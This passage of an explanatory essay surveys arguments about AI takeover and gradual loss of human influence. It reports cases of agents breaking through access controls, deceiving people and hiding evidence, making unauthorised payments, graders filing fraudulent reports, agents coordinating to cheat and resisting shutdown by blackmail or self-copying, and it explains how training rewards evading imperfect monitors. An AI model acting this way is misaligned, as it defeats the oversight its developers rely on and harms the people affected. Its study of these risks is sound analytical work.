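This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about misinformation or lost jobs. But the complaint about distraction is often about institutions. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a research funder has only so much money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point in its review of this debate. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented present harms harder to see, and it concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question.

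The experiments also can't measure the effect of decades of films. Most people in the group that read nothing had presumably heard of the Terminator long before they took part, so comparing the groups shows only the added effect of five alarming headlines.

In a small experiment within Clearer Thinking's study, about half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence closed by mentioning the possible end of all life on Earth. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With about 200 people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed an effect of the size Hoes and Gilardi found.

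### Whether the films make the danger sound like fiction

The films might also make people less willing to take the danger seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and similar stories help audiences imagine a loss of control. But they also argue that the charismatic heroes and killer robots give people the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" and not in serious policy debate.

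Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand stricter rules for AI, and they tested which messages would move people to act. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. They also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

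The test shows that messages about extinction persuade people less, but it doesn't show that the films are the reason. Trippenbach and colleagues give several other explanations. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so most parents can more easily imagine a chatbot harming their child. Any of these reasons could make the message less persuasive even if the films had never been made.

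More of Nader and colleagues' respondents found the *Terminator* films unrealistic than realistic, which is at least compatible with doubts about whether the danger is realistic. Testing whether the films cause people to dismiss the danger would require showing the same warning to people who had just watched one and people who hadn't, then comparing how seriously they took it.

### How the press explains AI doom in 2026

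The press still uses names from the films, as "Skynet Day" and the R Street Institute's headline about Terminators show, but it doesn't necessarily retell their story. Axios published its explainer in September 2026, after AI researchers publicly acknowledged some chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. In the explainer, AI might help people make biological or chemical weapons, or a rogue system might cripple a society's infrastructure with a huge cyberattack, but there is no robot army or computer that launches nuclear missiles.

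The Axios explainer shares some elements with *Terminator 2*. Like Skynet, the AI it describes might improve faster than people can follow, by helping to build more powerful versions of itself, and might resist shutdown. The AI might also copy itself and evade oversight. Axios mentions kill switches as a possible safeguard.

An Axios explainer on AI dangers covers sudden takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate mass harm and, briefly, the centralisation of power. It leaves out gradual disempowerment. One explainer doesn't represent the whole press, but its choice of dangers is a useful sign of what general readers now learn.

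## Sudden takeover by misaligned AI

Misaligned AI could suddenly take over without violence, unlike Skynet, which wages war on humans. Paul Christiano described the result in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

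The modern argument that this could happen has five steps:

1. Companies build capable AI that pursues long-term goals.
2. Training gives it goals that nobody chose.
3. It behaves well while it is too weak to win.
4. It gains the means to overpower people.
5. It acts.

Evidence that training can produce unwanted goals has grown a lot since 2025, but the claim that AI could overpower everyone is still based mostly on arithmetic and reasoning.

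### Agents that plan ahead

A chatbot that answers one question and stops has little use for money, allies or spare computers. An agent, meaning an AI that carries out a task through many actions of its own, has more use for them. Companies build agents because customers will pay for work they don't have to supervise. During 2025, agents became able to automate software tasks that took hours, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. (So8res is Nate Soares's username.)

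An agent that keeps trying is a better product than one that gives up at the first obstacle, so companies have a reason to train for persistence. In the MIRI essay *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented.

An AI can work hard on a task for a day without caring what the world looks like in ten years. Companies could limit AI to short jobs with clear endings, which would remove much of its reason to seek lasting power, but they would lose the income from agents that can run a project for a year. AI might also remain bad at long-term autonomous planning, which Axios lists among the abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before humanity could lose control of it.

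### Goals nobody chose

Developers train agents partly by reward. A program scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting goals. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses how this training affects whether an agent follows safety rules when it earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule.

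Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing the mission and loses 10 if it is caught breaking the rules. An agent that follows the rules succeeds 40% of the time, so it averages 4 points. An agent that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time, and the monitor catches it 30% of the time, so it averages 9 minus 3, or 6 points. Training will favour breaking the rules unless the monitor catches more than half of the violations. More training can make this worse, because the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor catches only 10% of violations, breaking the rules averages 8 points.

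Baum argues that such an agent will treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its makers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in one and ignore them in the other.

A case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had some of these features. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that tried to get data from a government website. The site blocked its request, but the agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it carried on. The automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the agent's responses as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's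 highest prize, suspects a similar cause behind the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that a scoring program still gives a reward when it misses a successful cheat.

Training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Owain Evans and his team trained a language model on a narrow task, and it then praised dictators and offered malicious advice, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*.

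These results show that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not that the underlying goals would be bad enough to lead to a takeover. The hospital-data agent's questions suggest that it had learned something about ethics, though not enough to stop it. Pursuing a high score is very different from trying to rule the world. But a much more capable system that prioritized its score above everything else might have a reason to seize control of whatever produces the score, and to keep people from taking it back.

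The argument would fail here if developers could control an AI's goals. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) proposes first making sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue. It would then have to behave the same way in situations where going rogue could succeed. This is difficult to check, because a realistic test would give a possibly hostile AI a real opportunity to go rogue. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

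### Good behaviour while weak

To wait for the right moment to act, as Skynet fails to do, an AI would have to recognise when people are testing it. Christiano said that AI systems can already do this, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

AI agents have also deceived people outside a laboratory. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public website during a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, then deceived the people who stood in its way and hid the evidence.

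Lying to finish a task is much easier than behaving well for years while waiting for an opportunity. The agents in these cases broke rules as soon as the rules got in their way, and people eventually noticed. A patient AI would not show up in a record of such cases, so its absence neither rules one out nor suggests that one exists.

Concealment would fail if people could see what an AI was planning. Many models write down their reasoning as they work, which is how OpenAI learned about the hospital-data agent's doubts. A long plot would stay hidden only if the AI kept it out of those notes or their readers missed it. People would also have to discover the plot in time. The four cases that OpenAI disclosed in October all happened in June, but Forlini reports that the company discovered three of them only in August or September. A two-month delay could matter far more if an agent were preparing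 a takeover than if it had copied hospital statistics.

### Enough copies to win

Many takeover stories rely on superintelligence. Bostrom, for example, imagines an AI that invents new weapons, breaks into computers everywhere and manipulates people with superhuman skill. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people, if enough copies worked together.

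His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes much more computing than running it. When training ends, the same computers can run copies of the finished system. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

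That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do any job that a skilled person can do remotely. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines, or find ways to run more copies on the machines they already had.

These are 2022 estimates for an AI that nobody had built. Karnofsky took them from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fitted AI arriving around 2036. His cost of running a copy was about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing only that cost to the central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. Using the report's central estimate for every value would give more than 300 million copies, but at a later date.

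The number of copies also depends on the size of the training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be a ten-thousandth of the size that Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needs as much computing as he assumed, that amount could run only about 30,000 copies for a year, which is the workforce of a large company. The real number could be much higher, because this calculation leaves out the other computers that a company owns or could rent.

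People could switch off the servers, so numbers alone would not give the copies power. Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to find somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps by recruiting human allies or making a deal with a government. They could then build up computers, factories and weapons until they outmatched everyone else. If these assets officially belonged to people, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

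Bilge (2026), of the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites that warning but worries more about people using AI against each other. Even an AI that controlled the internet would need electricity, spare parts and a way to stop people from cutting cables.

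Karnofsky's argument also depends on the copies cooperating against people. If most stayed loyal, or if rival companies' AIs opposed each other, 300 million copies could defend humanity as well as attack it. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if the AIs on every side joined forces. He thinks it at least reasonably likely that AIs built in very similar ways would share many goals, but says there is no clear answer. This reply is fairly convincing for copies of a single model but weaker for models from competing companies, since even a small difference in goals could give powerful AIs a reason to fight over who gets what.

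### The decision to act

An AI with the motive and means to take over would attack only if it expected that to go better than the alternatives, such as waiting or bargaining with people. Even if it could win, it would hold back if it cared enough about people or rules.

Karnofsky compares a sudden AI takeover to a revolution. Rebels avoid isolated attacks that would fail, then rise together when they see a real chance. He expects some warning signs, but people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly, so the signs might not leave enough time to respond. One objection is that a revolution usually has supporters on both sides, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have reason to unite against it.

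Christiano doubts that people would unite so easily. In the lecture that Gibbs reports, he said that an AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government took drastic action to shut AI down, a person on the street might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or the government was abusing its power. The AI could succeed by keeping people arguing for long enough, without convincing everyone that it was innocent.

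### The claim that everyone would die

Karnofsky argues in his essay that AI could defeat humanity if it tried, but he leaves the question of why it would try for later. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (September 2025), arguing that superintelligence would have a reason to try and would succeed.

They also helped write *The Problem*, which makes a case similar to the book's. In it, Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI will not stop at human ability. Their example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from losing every match against even the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. If general ability followed the same course, a company would have little time to study a human-level system before it had a much stronger one. They think superintelligence would very likely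 pursue the wrong goals, and they expect that building it with today's methods and understanding would end in human extinction, though they think sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent this.

Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that provide no energy, which satisfy the taste without serving its purpose. Similarly, an AI's goals might match its makers' wishes during training, then lead to behavior they don't want once the AI has options it never had before.

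On this view, good behaviour by weaker systems offers little reassurance, because the decisive test comes when an AI is strong enough to take over, and humanity can't repeat that test if the AI fails it. Someone who expects more gradual progress can reply that developers have a chance to learn from survivable mistakes in each generation. Go is also an unusually favourable case for fast progress, because a program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, while an AI can't practise taking over the world that way.

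The claim in the book's title also requires near certainty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence has long-term goals, a 90% chance that any such goals are badly wrong, and a 90% chance that badly wrong goals lead it to kill everyone. The overall chance that everyone dies is then about 73%, which is terrifying but leaves more than a one-in-four chance of survival. Even a successful takeover might not kill everyone, since the AI could have reasons to spare people.

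### The tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, AI agents in laboratory tests had tried to avoid shutdown after learning of plans to switch them off, for example by blackmailing an engineer or copying their code to another computer. These tests show that a model can put its own operation ahead of people's wishes, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. Researchers designed the situations to reveal such choices, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

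The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. The report preceded the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, which draws on an interview with the report's chair. Most of the known incidents happened after that.

OpenAI began publishing cases of model misalignment in September, when it released six reports alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By 16 October it had described 19, most of them from May or June. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it. It questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the latest case, from 6 October, an automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation, which is a particular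 problem for OpenAI because it relies on AI to grade other AI.

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe more organised behaviour by groups of agents at OpenAI, which coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents chose leaders, pressured one another and investigated what would happen to them when they ended. Several such groups formed and disappeared, one after another.

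Axios names five things that AI would have to do much better before people could lose control: plan over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get into real-world systems and resist shutdown. The later incidents show agents getting into real systems, and OpenAI's late discoveries show that its oversight was poor. The report's finding is therefore too old to describe the systems of December 2026. But the incidents don't prove that it is now false, because in the published accounts no agent kept control of anything important when people were determined to take it back.

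The agents' goals were also much smaller than a takeover. The hospital-data agent was trying to complete a research task, and the model with the wallet was trying to complete a test. Such cases are good evidence of unwanted goals and rule-breaking under pressure, but weaker evidence of long-term ambition. We also can't use them to estimate how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and we don't have the number of uneventful runs.

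After the incidents, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes support LeCun's expectation that engineers will notice bad behaviour and correct it. Baum is less hopeful. Better monitors help, but a method that rewards agents for getting past them creates a contest that could be disastrous for people to lose even once.

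### Christiano's warning

Christiano has worked on these problems for a decade. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and later led the US government's AI Safety Institute. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he has long believed that AI would advance relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but gives his estimates as a private citizen.

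In his November lectures, Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". His more precise estimates, from the lectures and from his interview with Patel, depend on how fast companies move:

| Event | Period | Assumption about AI development | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | One year | His overall expectation | About 10% |
| Takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
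| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | Perhaps 1 in 3 |
| Takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | Roughly a coin flip |

These estimates are judgements, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lectures and puts his own p(doom) at 10% to 20%, calls such numbers "a wild guess", Axios reports. But readers can examine Christiano's reasons separately from his numbers.

Christiano expects misalignment because, as Field reports, training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and because AI systems are learning to game the grading. He expects trouble soon because AI increasingly does AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him calling this his main worry for the very short term. Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI, until the systems improve faster than people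 can check them.

Christiano also thinks companies would struggle to slow down at that point, because a rival could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He thinks the security work would take months, perhaps a year.

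### Whether institutions would slow a takeover

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. An AI might find promising drugs very quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, and not something like a separate species.

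Christiano's best reply is that a takeover would not have to wait for society to adopt AI. An AI system could break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital had refused to buy it. The research that worries him most happens inside AI companies, which are eager to use their own systems and need nobody's approval. He argues in the interview with Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it.

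Kapoor and colleagues answer the part about research well by pointing to a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Constantin reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because of hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI. Those results are impressive, but mathematical proofs are easy to check. Taking power from governments would be about as open-ended as a task can be, with opponents and no second attempt.

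They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety doesn't depend on every AI being aligned. For example, a power grid could keep working after an AI had broken into its computers, or a bank could check a suspicious payment by other means. Such defences would help against a human-level AI that relied on weak security, but less against a superintelligence that could find ways around them faster than people could build them.

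The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger against predictions that AI will quickly transform medicine or the economy than against the possibility of a takeover. Its most important claim against Christiano's timetable is that AI can't yet do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If agents begin to produce research that expert reviewers accept, one of the best reasons to expect more time will be gone.

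## Gradual loss of human influence

Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to slow AI down. "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, examines what would happen to those institutions if AI did most of the work in them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the version published by the International Conference on Machine Learning, start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, despite problems such as wars and pollution. Some of the controls behind this are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others are implicit and exist because institutions can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and clerks. A company needs staff, who could leave, and a general needs soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. These needs, which nobody designed as safeguards, give powerful people a reason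 to keep everyone else reasonably content.

If AI can do the work that institutions now need people to do, those institutions would no longer depend on human cooperation. People would then lose the implicit control that comes from being needed, and explicit controls such as voting would weaken too. People could still elect a politician, but that politician might rely on AI to propose, write and carry out laws.

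*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people could begin to lose influence to AI. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and a politician wins an election with the help of AI advisers. Both do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. The AI systems follow their instructions throughout, but their targets, such as profit or approval ratings, only roughly match what is good for people.

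### The economy

Most people influence the economy through their work and their spending, which they fund mostly with wages. If AI replaced their labour, they would lose the power to strike and much of their power as customers, so companies would produce for whoever still had money.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people stage coups, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because AI workers are cheap to copy, and the AIs would have nothing left to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects a few people to become extremely rich, which is a serious problem but different from everybody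 losing control.

Kulveit replied below the essay that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can still earn money, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioners' position.

Kulveit also doubts that legally owning something means controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over that money and now has almost none. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history of the monarchy is therefore a poor precedent for a painless loss of power, but it does show that people can keep a formal title after losing the power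 that came with it.

An illustrative calculation shows why real control matters. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and spend part of the returns, so their capital grows by 4% a year. AI-run organisations that answer to no one own the other 1% and reinvest everything, and their capital grows by 10% a year. The organisations would own as much as humanity after about 82 years. If they had human shareholders who could sell the assets or replace the management, the same growth would make those shareholders rich.

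### Culture

In the past, a culture had to keep its members alive and productive. A movement that persuaded everyone to stop farming would soon have died out because its members would have starved. If AI does the farming, ideas that harm people can spread without destroying the economy. Davidson thinks this is one of the best points in Kulveit and colleagues' paper. They add that AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and could exploit their psychological weaknesses.

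Davidson expects the audience to limit the damage from addictive content, because people who fall for it will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He points to people in India and Pakistan whose anonymous accounts on the social network X influence right-wing American debate, and even what Elon Musk thinks, though Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are.

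That example shows that poor outsiders can influence a rich man's opinions, so people could keep most of the money and still lose control of their culture. It doesn't show that AI content would turn people against their own interests. Another commenter noted that attention may be cheap to win. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of all content, that content could still be as engaging as the other 99%, and people might prefer it.

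### The state and the intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. One cause is that a government that gets its revenue from oil has little incentive to educate its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to have even less incentive to invest in people, because oil still takes some human labour to extract and eventually runs out.

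In a hypothetical example, a state collects $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. AI then replaces most workers and the economy grows, so revenue doubles to $200 billion, but nearly all of it now comes from companies that own AI.

| Illustrative figures, per year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | $80bn | $10bn |
| Revenue from taxes on companies | $20bn | $190bn |
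| Extra revenue from schooling that raises wages by 10% | $8bn | $1bn |
| Wage taxes lost if a strike stops a tenth of the year's work | $8bn | $1bn |

If the schooling costs $5 billion a year, it earns the treasury a net $3 billion before AI and loses it $4 billion afterwards. Before AI, granting strikers a concession worth $6 billion costs the state less than sitting out the strike, but afterwards it costs six times as much as the strike. The state can afford the schools and the concession more easily than ever, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

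A government that can lose an election may still have a political reason to care what voters want, wherever its money comes from. But the elections would have to be fair and the results binding, because voters would have little else to bargain with.

Resource income alone doesn't determine how well a state looks after its people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

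Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could spot a rebellion early and put it down with cheap drones. They are more hopeful about democracy. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite 2019 research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

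Norway's experience with oil is encouraging for established democracies, but AI would be a harder test. Norway's government still needed Norwegians to serve as police officers, soldiers and civil servants, and AI might replace them too.

### How one loss leads to another

People could lose influence at an increasing rate, because each loss makes the next one easier. AI companies with enormous profits might lobby for lower taxes, leaving the government less money to give to people without wages. Those people might spend more time with media made by AI and come to think it natural for AI to make decisions. They might then vote for politicians who hand over more public services to AI, which would make the companies even richer.

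Davidson asks why the feedback between money, votes and culture couldn't work in reverse. People start out with all three kinds of influence, so they could use each to protect the others. For example, wealthy citizens could pay for political campaigns, and voters could tax AI. One of the paper's authors replied that the most worrying possibility was that people would come to believe in handing over power as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that competition could spread this belief even while people remained rich. The case for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on competition to start the decline, because the feedback could just as well keep human influence stable.

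In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. The many Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs could form a large political movement. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, so human influence is unlikely to decline uniformly worldwide.

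Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain one. Jedlička is right that this dismisses revolt too quickly. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would have its best chance early, before AI has replaced many people, though the danger would be hard to see then. Jedlička's alternative isn't peaceful either, since it includes a possible conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The expectation of very advanced AI could also set off serious unrest before the AI exists.

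The loss would also have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, meaning that no realistic way of restoring human influence remained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they will never get it back. Citizens of an occupied country, for example, may have almost no say in how it is run and still regain it when the occupier leaves.

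### Why good advisers might not prevent it

If AI were obedient and honest, people could ask it where the trend was heading. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could then lose their power. There are only dozens of them, so they could make a deal. They would have superintelligent assistants to warn them and strong selfish reasons to listen. They would also have time to act, because they could see the problem developing. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

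The paper replies that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, and that better AI wouldn't necessarily fix this. It adds that a leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others to keep up in the meantime. Even people who all want to cooperate can also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

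Kulveit also disputes that dozens of people control these institutions. He thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their organisations more than they direct them. If a government's AI is loyal to the government as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice an AI working around them and change its goals.

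Davidson then tried to construct the best version of the scenario. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them. The companies stop offering honest answers on certain topics because those answers make them look bad. Some people still use a truthful AI, but everyone else hears its warnings as attacks from a rival political camp. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because the companies' employees would want truthful AI and partly because people would live much longer. Cultures often change radically when an older generation dies, and that would no longer happen.

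The replies apply better to companies than to heads of state. A manager who learns that an AI strategy will harm humanity in 50 years still has to compete next year, and may lose the job for refusing to use it. The leaders of a few powerful countries have much more freedom to act on a warning, if they trust one another enough to act together.

Even a single person can lose control by relying on advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who consults an AI repeatedly while its influence over them grows. The model measures their loss by the goals they had at the start:

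loss = what they could have achieved alone − what their own choices can still secure

For example, someone who could have reached 70 points without the adviser, but can now secure only 55, has lost 15. A benevolent adviser can make up for some of the loss. In this model, the person keeps the same goals but has less power to achieve them. It leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes those goals, which is closer to what Kulveit fears from culture.

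### A comfortable life without power

Some versions of this future sound pleasant. 80,000 Hours grants that people could flourish in a society managed by benevolent AI, or could one day choose to leave the future to AI systems they regard as worthy descendants. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AI, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. He compares letting them make the big decisions to putting a ten-year-old in charge.

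Unlike a ten-year-old, who grows up and takes over, permanently disempowered people would always depend on AI systems and institutions that need nothing from them in return. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the life of cattle on an industrial farm. 80,000 Hours also worries that AI systems without any conscious experience could gradually replace people.

How people lose control also affects how dangerous the loss is. People who gave up control deliberately, after checking that the AI was trustworthy and keeping a way to take it back, would be in a much better position than people who gradually came to depend on AI because their competitors did.

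### Whether this is just misalignment

Davidson thinks that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. Part of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit says that his argument holds for AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between the two tolerably well. The argument would fail for AI that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but that is a far higher standard than what most people call alignment.

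An AI that maximises a company's profits because its makers asked it to is aligned in the ordinary sense, even if it helps make most people powerless. But the danger is much greater if AI is somewhat misaligned, because people would then rely on AI advisers and managers that don't quite represent them.

Davidson doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI researchers work on the problem, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the AIs were aligned enough to help, they would soon improve alignment further. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This is a good reason to expect that partial misalignment wouldn't last, but it assumes that companies would pay for the research and use the results. One of the paper's authors expects safer AI to be considerably less capable, in which case competition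 could keep companies from adopting a solution they already had.

### From slow decline to sudden collapse

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario can end with every institution running smoothly, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. For comparison, a power grid with 20% spare capacity can lose a tenth of its plants without a blackout, but the same loss causes one if years of smaller failures have used up that capacity.

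Her example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos have made it hard to know what is true, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments can't restore order because people no longer believe official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

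To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from a global shock. Her scenario could plausibly lead to a terrible disaster, but it is much less clear that the collapse would be permanent, since the survivors would still have the knowledge to rebuild and might face no hostile AI.

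Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow failure that could turn into a fast one. Christiano wrote then that a powerful AI quickly overwhelming humanity was probably not how things would go wrong, though he now warns of a takeover within three years.

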